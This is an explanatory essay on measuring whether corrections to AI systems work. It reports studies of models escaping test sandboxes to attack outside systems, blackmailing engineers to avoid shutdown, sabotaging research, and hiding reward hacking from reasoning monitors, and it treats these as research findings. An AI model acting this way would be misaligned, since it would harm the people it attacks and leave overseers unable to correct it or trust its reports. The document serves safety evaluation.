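The simplest way to test a correction is to run the same cases on checkpoints (copies of the model's weights) saved just before and just after it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) uses this design to study the cause of a failure instead of a fix. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks where models can earn reward by cheating. In simulated exercises, this model broke out of its isolated test environment and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training behaved less badly, as did several of Anthropic's public models. In a simulated attack on the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic found that a version of Opus 4.8 trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs, while the released Opus 4.8 never did.

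Comparing checkpoints from before and after a correction doesn't separate the effect of the correction from the effects of extra training in general. Kaplan's Qwen model, for example, refused far fewer harmful requests after training only on correct medical advice. A better comparison model starts from the same checkpoint and gets the same amount of training on the same data, except for the correction. To make one for the refund agent, the maker could replace the training conversations about forbidden refunds with ordinary ones about baggage.

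Developers can also compare checkpoints from different stages of training to find out where a behavior comes from. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained a Gemini model through only the first two stages, initial training on text and supervised fine-tuning. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from these two stages rather than from later ones such as reinforcement learning, but warned that this may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini. Many influences also act at once within a single stage. For reinforcement learning, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for measuring how much each influence makes a trait more or less common.

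### Training seeds

A number called the seed determines random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, so two models trained in the same way with different seeds can have different failure rates. If one model is trained with a correction and one without it, a difference in their failure rates may be due to these random choices rather than the correction. Testing each model on more conversations does not rule this out.

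Suppose failure rates vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of *σ*. With *S* training runs of each version and *n* fresh test conversations per run, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √{[2*σ*² + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*] / *S*}.

If a correction lowers the refund agent's failure rate from 8% to 2% in a test with 200 conversations per version, the 6-point improvement has a standard error of 2.2 points, ignoring variation between training seeds. The improvement is then 2.8 standard errors from zero. If the standard deviation between seeds, *σ*, is 2 points, the standard error rises to 3.6 points, and the improvement is only 1.7 standard errors from zero, which isn't significant. Testing each version on 10,000 conversations raises this to 2.1 standard errors. Training three models of each version and testing each model on 200 conversations raises it to 2.9,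 with 1,200 conversations in total instead of 20,000.

A developer deciding whether to release a retrained model only has to test that model against the old one, since customers will never use the models that other seeds would have produced. To find out whether the training data would work again, for example on next year's model, it needs to train with several seeds. Few developers can afford to repeat the full training of a large model. They can instead branch several short runs from a late checkpoint or experiment on smaller models, though a correction may work differently at another size.

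### Editing single facts

Researchers who change single facts in a model's weights, which they call model editing, usually judge an edit by three criteria. Suppose an airline moves its head office from Montreal to Toronto and someone edits a model to match:

| Criterion | What the edited model should do |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Answer "Toronto" to the question used for the edit |
| Generalization | Answer "Toronto" when the question has other wording |
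| Locality | Give the same answers as before about other airlines |

They correspond to the claims that a fix works on the recorded case, works on similar cases and makes nothing else worse.

Published edits often scored close to 100% for reliability, but the usual test was much too easy. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared it with a more realistic test, in which the model writes the whole answer itself. The usual test relies on teacher forcing, which means that after each piece of the answer, the test feeds the model the correct piece, even if the model would have written something else. Suppose the new answer is "New York City", but the edited model would begin with "Los". The test marks that word wrong, gives the model "New" anyway, and then credits it for continuing with "York" and "City". The model scores two out of three, although a user would have read "Los Angeles". The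 usual test also stops at the length of the correct answer, so it ignores anything the model would have added.

The table shows how often four ways of editing a Llama 2 model succeed on QAEdit, a set of edits based on common question-answering tests. FT-M fine-tunes part of the model. MEND uses a second network to compute the change. ROME and MEMIT calculate a change to the layers thought to store the fact.

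| Method | Edited question, usual test | Edited question, realistic test | Reworded question, usual test | Reworded question, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 61.1% | 96.6% | 56.0% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 90.0% | 32.8% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 74.4% | 41.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 79.1% | 45.0% |

On average, reliability fell from 96% in the usual test to 52% in the realistic one. The usual test also missed large differences between methods. On ZsRE, another set of edits, MEND and ROME both scored about 96% to 97% in the usual test, but in the realistic one MEND scored 28.8% and ROME scored 74.1%.

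These experiments changed one fact at a time in a small model from 2023, so the percentages don't predict how well corrections of behavior will hold up in current models. But the testing mistake is easy to repeat. An engineer could test the retrained refund agent by starting each of its replies with "Unfortunately" and checking that it goes on to refuse. It nearly always would, because the opening word largely determines the rest. The test wouldn't show whether the agent still refuses when it generates the whole reply, as it will with customers.

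### Training close to the test, and far from it

An edit can't correct a behavior such as blackmail by inserting a single right answer, because there isn't one. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behavior out of its own models. The researchers measured misbehavior in three honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong: blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

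The obvious correction was to train on similar scenarios. The researchers generated thousands of them, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model didn't take the bait, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on those. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated better responses by adding instructions that made the model discuss its values and reasons, and removed the instructions before training. A last set of training data contained no honeypots at all. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice:

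| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, model doesn't take the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, model also explains its reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two corrections looked equally good on the honeypots but differed in a broader automated audit of the model's behavior. Training on scenarios similar to the honeypots did not reduce misbehavior in the audit, while the model trained on advice got the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues therefore call training this close to the test risky, because it removes the failures that evaluators would have noticed and leaves most of the others. They saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic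 had trained on synthetic honeypots. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such honeypots.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The misbehavior rate was about 1% when Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution (a document describing how Claude should behave), but 19% when the researchers skipped that step. A team that tried only the unrevised responses might have concluded that training on advice doesn't work.

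The researchers used the honeypots to compare many versions of the training data, so the honeypots influenced which data they chose even though the model wasn't trained on them. This selection probably makes the best results look slightly too good, but luck can't explain a drop from 22% to 1%. The audit is the more important check on whether the correction transferred, though it also covers a limited set of situations.

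A trained correction can also wear off when training continues. To test for this, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller model. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three were also trained on synthetic documents about the constitution, and two of these were given further examples of good behavior. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm. Every version improved, and the three trained on the documents kept their advantage. The researchers don't claim that the added training would protect a model whose later tasks reward cheating.

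Kutasov and colleagues consider training on near copies of a failure sensible for narrow problems, such as one particular jailbreak. Conversations about forbidden refunds are suitable training data if the refund agent's only fault is promising those refunds. But if it makes those promises because it tries to please every customer, it may still promise free upgrades after training on the same data.

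### More training tasks and less biased reasoning

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with early forms of the tasks meant to teach the model limits and one without them. The version without them did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the gap was within the range of differences between earlier training runs. Employees also found this version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

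One training run of each version may have been too few to reveal a real difference, or the tests may have contained few situations where the tasks would matter.

The gap was clearer in the later evaluation of biased reasoning, where the branch with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 and the released model, Mythos 5, averaged 4.1 (lower is better). Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning before the incident, so nobody could have adjusted the training to improve this score, which makes the evaluation a strong held-out test. But Anthropic chose scenarios that drew biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other released models, which may exaggerate how much worse Mythos 5 is than the unreleased branch. The comparison also includes only one training run per branch, and the branches may have differed in more than the extra tasks. The result is good evidence that the branches differ, but it is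 less clear that the extra tasks are the reason.

Anthropic also counted milder biased reasoning during training, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules. Late in training, the rate was 2.0% of episodes for Mythos 5 and 2.5% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. But on the held-out scenarios, Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.6, far better than Mythos 5. The training rates are hard to compare because the two models trained on different mixes of tasks, and a developer who watched only those rates would have missed the improvement.

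### Corrections that depend on a cue

A correction that works in one setting can fail in another. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its safety training was apparently tied in part to the character called Claude. A company that sells the same model under its own brand name could get less benefit from the correction than the tests suggested.

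The presence of tools may have been another such cue. Nearly all of Claude Sonnet 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the honeypots had the model act on its own with tools. In a later experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system messages to chat-based training tasks. The model never needed the tools, but its behavior in the honeypots improved somewhat faster than with the plain chats. Because the researchers made both changes at once, it is unclear how much each contributed.

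In Anthropic's replays of its security incidents, Opus 5's behavior depended heavily on which incident was replayed. The company restored three recorded attacks to a point just before a harmful action and had different models take the next turn. In the record of Mythos 5's attack, Opus 5 held back from the harmful action every time, while Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time. In the record of an attack by an unreleased research model, Opus 5 almost never held back, while Mythos 5 did so about 38% of the time. Replaying only the Mythos 5 attack would have made the problem look solved in Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 was more consistent, holding back roughly 75% to 85% of the time in all three records.

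Even the consistent result calls for some caution. Each record exists because one model failed in it, so other models will tend to look better there. On the record of Mythos 5's attack, for example, most of the older models held back more than half the time. Anthropic also notes that a model's behavior in a single turn, following a different model's actions, is a poor guide to what it would do from the start.

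To find such gaps, the maker of the refund agent would run the old and retrained models with and without each suspected cue, and calculate the correction's effect in each condition. It might change the agent's name, remove its booking tools or switch the conversation to French. Showing that a correction is weaker under a cue requires measuring four failure rates instead of two, and detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many runs as detecting one effect of the same size. The obvious cues to test first are those that stayed constant throughout the training data.

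### Google's penalty on written reasoning

A correction can also stop the measure itself from working. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers.

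A model can avoid this kind of penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. The second option still earns the reward for passing the test, so training can easily favor it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
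| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The problem had grown in the solutions, but an engineer who counted only open discussion of shortcuts would have reported that the penalty removed more than half of it.

The last row gives a share of the shortcuts, not of all the model's attempts. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that number rose by 26%, as the signs of shortcuts in the solutions did, then the number it took silently would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. On that assumption, the number of words about shortcuts fell much faster than the number of shortcuts mentioned, perhaps because the model wrote about each one more briefly. Someone who counted every shortcut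 mentioned in the reasoning would have seen a 10% improvement, even though shortcuts had become 26% more common.

The training changed how much a monitor could detect, just as a fix can change a judge's mistakes. A monitor that relied on the model's reasoning could catch at most 89% of shortcuts at the start of training and at most 64% at the end.

For comparison, Google did a similar run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less. It doesn't establish that the penalty caused the 26% rise in signs of shortcuts, which could come from ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks with loopholes. Both conclusions rest on a small run that was not part of any released model, so the sizes of the changes could differ elsewhere.

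Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. The reasoning is valuable because models often state there that they plan to cheat. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, a monitor that read an agent's reasoning detected cheating much better than one that saw only its actions and outputs. Avoiding penalties on the reasoning takes care. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on written reasoning, and traced the error to several faulty configurations. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system, partly to prevent a repeat.

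The main test of a fine-tuning correction should therefore measure the harmful act itself, using a signal that training did not reward or penalize. Google's engineers could look for shortcuts in the solutions. If the maker of the refund agent trains with a penalty on the phrase "your refund is approved", it should have people read a sample of replies from both models for promises in any wording. Rewards for good behavior need the same check. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview partly because the model was earning a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding large numbers of disclaimers. Counting disclaimers would have made this look like progress.

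## How often is anyone checking, and why so seldom?

Few developers who change a prompt publish anything that would show whether the change worked. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) collected 1,262 prompt changes from 243 open-source projects, up to August 2024. They tried to run the old and new prompts in 101 projects where developers had documented a change, but only 7 had usable public test cases or example inputs. In four of those, the model's replies changed as the developer had intended. In two the replies stayed the same, and in one they changed in a way nobody had asked for. Four successes out of seven are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 25% to 84%, so the study is better evidence of how rarely projects publish test material than of how often prompt changes work.

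Developers seldom write down what a prompt change was for. Of 931 commit messages (the notes programmers attach to each saved change), 204 mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were as vague as "Tweak prompts". Only 62, or 7% of the total, gave any detail. Anyone who wants to test an old fix may first have to guess what behavior it was meant to change.

### What open-source projects test

Two larger studies looked at the tests themselves. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 popular open-source agent projects. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sampled 759 test functions from agent applications and the toolkits developers use to build them. A test function is a short program that checks one thing.

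| What the researchers looked for | Where they looked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 157 projects (Dai and colleagues) | 87% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or attack tests | The same 157 projects | 50% |
| Tests with planted instructions or similar attacks | The same 157 projects | 5% |
| Tests of tools, databases and similar parts | 759 test functions (Hasan and colleagues) | 34% |
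| Tests of the language model's part | The same 759 functions | 5% |
| Tests of prompts | The same 759 functions | about 1% |

Developers mostly test the parts of an AI system that behave the same way every time. The four prompt-based systems that Lin and Liu examined follow this pattern. OpenHands has tests that its templates turn into prompt text correctly, and aider has tests that its software can read the model's replies. A refund agent could pass tests like these and still promise a refund to everyone who asked. In older machine-learning projects, by contrast, tests of the model took up 24 to 30% of the effort.

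Dai and colleagues may overstate how often developers check, because they recorded only whether a project contained a given kind of test. The half of projects that had evaluations may never rerun them after changing a prompt. Hasan and colleagues may understate it, because they counted individual unit tests. They may have missed evaluation scripts that developers keep elsewhere, and an evaluation with a thousand cases could count as one test. The 1% figure also rests on only about eight functions, and it does not show that 99% of agent projects never test their prompts.

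### Rule files that mostly grow

In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in the rule files of 1,867 projects. The number of instructions in a file grew by 226% on average over its recorded life, and the median file ended up with 39. Two-thirds of the deleted instructions were lost in rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of a file at once. In 52 files tracked through such a rewrite, instructions then accumulated faster than before.

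Outside these rewrites, developers were less likely to delete an instruction the older it was. Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why they added it. Only 0.9% of instructions had a recorded reason, and developers deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. Old instructions might also survive because they are the good ones. Chakrabarti tested one version of that explanation, which fit the data worse than forgetting did, but acknowledges that the evidence is only correlational.

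Chakrabarti tested the explanation directly by having language models maintain prompts over 51 rounds. Some models could attach a comment to each instruction, recording the failure that led to it, a guess at the cause and what happened afterward. Their prompts ended up 1.4% larger than a reference set of instructions, compared with 211% larger for models that couldn't leave comments. Both kinds of prompt met 44% of the hidden requirements, so in this experiment the comments kept prompts shorter but didn't make them work better.

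Chakrabarti also argues that nobody can safely prune a long prompt by testing alone. Overlapping instructions can hide each other's effects, so a complete check would have to test every combination, and 39 instructions have about 550 billion. This is a good explanation for why old rules are hard to remove, but not for why new ones go untested, since testing a new rule takes only two versions of the prompt, one with it and one without.

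A growing set of rules also doesn't show that nobody is testing, since a team could measure every rule and keep them all because they all work. It is also unclear how many of the added rules are fixes. In the survey reported in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), 78% of practitioners said they changed rules to correct AI errors. But when the researchers classified 504 rule changes in open-source projects, only 32 (6%) were corrections. They suggest that people remember errors because errors are irritating. A simpler explanation is that respondents could choose several reasons, so a developer who made one correction in fifty changes would still count toward the 78%.

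Of the 32 corrections, 22 added a rule and only 3 deleted one. Among all 504 changes, Cai and colleagues found just 9 meant to remove obsolete or redundant rules.

The same study comes closest to checking the effect of rule changes across many real projects. For 160 rules that a program could verify, the researchers measured how well each project complied over the five commits before the rule changed and the five after. Average compliance rose from 49% to 72%. It was highest, at 76%, in the commit that changed the rule, and fell to about 65% four or five commits later. Cai and colleagues don't claim that the rules caused the rise, because developers may have edited the code by hand at the same time. For example, a developer who decides that all tests belong in one folder might well move the files and write the rule in the same commit.

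### Records with no place for the result

Some systems add a rule without checking whether it works. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes one in which a reviewer's comment on a coding agent's work becomes a permanent rule if the mistake could happen again. Each rule's record has fields for its category, the comment behind it, its scope, its rationale and the date, but none for whether the mistake came back. The paper describes loading the new rule in every later session as "preventing recurrence", but leaves scoring how well the rules work to future tools.

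Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had a stricter policy than most. It required a written rule or a code check for every agent mistake that could plausibly recur, and he logged the reason for each. But the policy didn't require testing whether the fix worked, and he had to reconstruct the recurrences later from his records.

Public incident databases have the same gap. Kumar and colleagues compared the main categories in four of them: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's incident monitor, the AIAAIC repository and MIT's incident tracker. The categories mostly cover the harm, its severity, its causes, the sector and the people or places affected. None covers whether a remedy worked, although individual reports may mention it.

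Adding a field would help only if somebody followed up. Even then, voluntary reports couldn't give a failure rate. NASA warns that the reports pilots and others send to its Aviation Safety Reporting System can't show how often a problem occurs.

### Why so few people check

Most of the possible explanations apply only to some fixes. The clearest example is the expense of testing fixes for rare failures. Confirming that a fix halved a 1% failure rate takes thousands of runs per version, and few teams will pay for that. But people also write rules to correct frequent failures. In the projects that Cai and colleagues measured, compliance was about 49% before the rule changed. If a new instruction raised compliance from 49% to 72%, about 67 runs per version would usually be enough to detect the improvement.

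Incomplete records are a better explanation for the lack of replays than for the lack of tests. Participants in a workshop described by De Martino and colleagues pointed out that a saved prompt alone may not be enough to reproduce a result. But a team without fuller records can still write twenty new conversations like the original failure and run both versions of the system on them.

Developers also tend to change several things at once. Tafreshipour and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the commits that changed a prompt were mainly adding features, so the prompt often changed along with the code. That estimate is rough, because a language model sorted the commits using a method with a reported accuracy of 51%. Bundled changes make it hard to compare complaints before and after a release. They are less of a problem offline, where an engineer can restore the old prompt in a copy of the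 new system and leave everything else alone.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* notes that general testing frameworks such as PyTest have no built-in way to judge outputs that vary from run to run. In a typical software project, one failed test can stop a release. The unpatched refund agent declines correctly 92% of the time, so a single-run test would stop about one release in twelve even if nobody had changed anything. Developers who keep getting false alarms may delete the test. Tools such as DeepEval, a library that scores replies with an LLM judge, can handle varied outputs, but Hasan and colleagues found DeepEval in only 1.1% of the test functions from applications and in none from frameworks. They suggest that developers may not know about such methods or may find them hard to learn.

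Often nobody has the job of checking. In a survey of 27 companies with AI products, *AlphaEval* (2026) found that 70% left testing to developers as a side task, 26% had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product, and 63% had little confidence that updating the model improved it. With so few companies, the 70% could easily be as low as 52% or as high as 84%, and the companies surveyed may not be typical. Still, this explanation could apply to almost any fix, however common the failure and however good the logs. Developers move on to other work after writing a patch, and the follow-up won't happen unless it is assigned to someone.

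There is less evidence for the remaining explanations. Urgency can justify releasing a plausible fix before testing it, especially if customers are losing money, but it can't explain why nobody tests the fix a month later. Rushing can, however, make a later test impossible if the old version is no longer available, as happened to outsiders who wanted to measure the effect of OpenAI's first patch for sycophancy.

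There may also be little reward for finding out that a fix failed. Testing a patch either confirms what colleagues already believe or reopens a problem they thought was closed. In the survey by Cai and colleagues, 80% of practitioners said that maintaining rules had significantly improved quality, while 18% reported rules that were ignored or did harm. Someone already convinced that a rule works has little reason to test it. But these are opinions about rules in general, and the survey doesn't show that incentives keep anyone from testing.

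Models may change before a test finishes. The general name "deepseek-chat" pointed to a new release about every two months, while a live test of the refund patch would take six weeks at 100 conversations a day. By the time the maker had a result, the model tested might be about to be replaced. This is a strong argument for faster tests, such as an offline comparison of 200 conversations per version, which can finish in a day. The maker can then rerun the same cases on the next model.

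### Fields where someone has to check

For decades, US regulations required medical device makers to verify or validate that a corrective action was effective and didn't adversely affect the device. People who say "it's fixed" usually make both claims without distinguishing them. In February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced that text with rules based on ISO 13485, an international quality standard. That standard also requires manufacturers to review whether corrective actions worked and to verify that they didn't make the device less safe. ISO 9001, a general quality standard used in many industries, likewise requires companies to review whether corrective actions worked.

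Requiring checks doesn't guarantee good ones. Inadequate procedures for corrective action have long been among the faults FDA inspectors cite most often. But inspectors can cite them only because manufacturers have a duty to check. An outside inspector who found an untested line in a chatbot's system message would usually have no rule to cite.

Hospital investigations can end without solving the problem. After a serious incident, many hospitals carry out a root cause analysis, in which a team works out why it happened and recommends changes. *Our Current Approach to Root Cause Analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) reviewed 302 of these analyses from one US institution over eight years. The same types of event kept happening despite repeated analyses. The most common recommendations were training, changes to procedures and reinforcement of existing policy. Training and policy reminders, like written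 rules for an agent, work only if whoever receives them remembers and follows them. The review had no comparison group, so the events might have been even more frequent without the recommendations.

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin et al., 2011) examined bug fixes to released versions of Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 15 to 24% of the sampled fixes, depending on the system, were incorrect and affected users. For bugs that depended on the timing of several processes, the figure was 39%. These bugs are the most similar to a language model's failures, because both appear on some runs and not on others. The percentages don't carry over to prompt patches, but this was mature software with experienced programmers and established testing, and there is no obvious reason to expect a line of English added to a prompt to do better.

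### What the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 require

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties after a failure on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 20, a provider whose system doesn't comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them. The investigation must include a risk assessment and corrective action.

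Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before it alters the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule would help anyone who later wants to measure a fix. Article 19 requires providers to keep any automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Neither article guarantees that the incident can be replayed, because a log can meet the legal requirements without containing every message the model received.

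Other articles require testing and monitoring in general. Under Article 9, providers must test a high-risk system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyze data on its performance throughout its life. A careful provider could meet these duties by comparing the system's failure rate with and without a correction, but none of these articles explicitly requires that comparison. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so these articles wouldn't apply to it. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately track and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, but it doesn't explicitly require them to check whether those measures worked either.

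ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how organizations manage AI, comes closer. When something doesn't meet the organization's requirements, clause 10.2 requires it to deal with the consequences, look for the cause, check for similar problems and take any action needed. It must then review the effectiveness of that action and record the results. The standard is voluntary. The clause also doesn't define effectiveness or specify a kind of test, so an organization could conceivably satisfy it by rerunning the system five times without a failure and recording that result.

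### Checks that outsiders don't see

Most of the evidence about testing comes from public files, and companies may measure much more than they publish. OpenAI's replays of ChatGPT conversations and Anthropic's line-by-line tests of Claude Code's system message are known because the companies chose to describe them. Other companies may run similar tests without disclosing them.

Teams without formal test sets may still compare versions. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 75% of the teams in its case studies had no curated set of tasks with expected results. They relied instead on A/B tests (which randomly split users between two versions), user feedback and monitoring. Only A/B tests have a built-in comparison group. The 75% figure doesn't separate the three methods, so it doesn't show how many teams could tell whether a fix had worked. In the study's separate survey, 26% of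 respondents said there was no meaningful baseline to compare their agent with.

Some fixes also aren't worth testing. If a rule against em-dashes fails, deleting the em-dash is less work than running a test 50 times per version, so it makes sense to add the rule and see what happens. This argument is weaker for a whole file of such rules. The median file has 39 instructions, and although each may be too trivial to test, together they can conflict or slow the agent down. A team could skip the individual tests and occasionally test the agent with and without the whole file.

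For failures that are common and easy to recreate, the price of running the model is seldom a good reason not to check. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replay of five old failures cost only $3.55. The larger obstacle was probably the time he spent reconstructing each situation. Developers could avoid much of that work by saving the task, the files and the model version when they write the fix.
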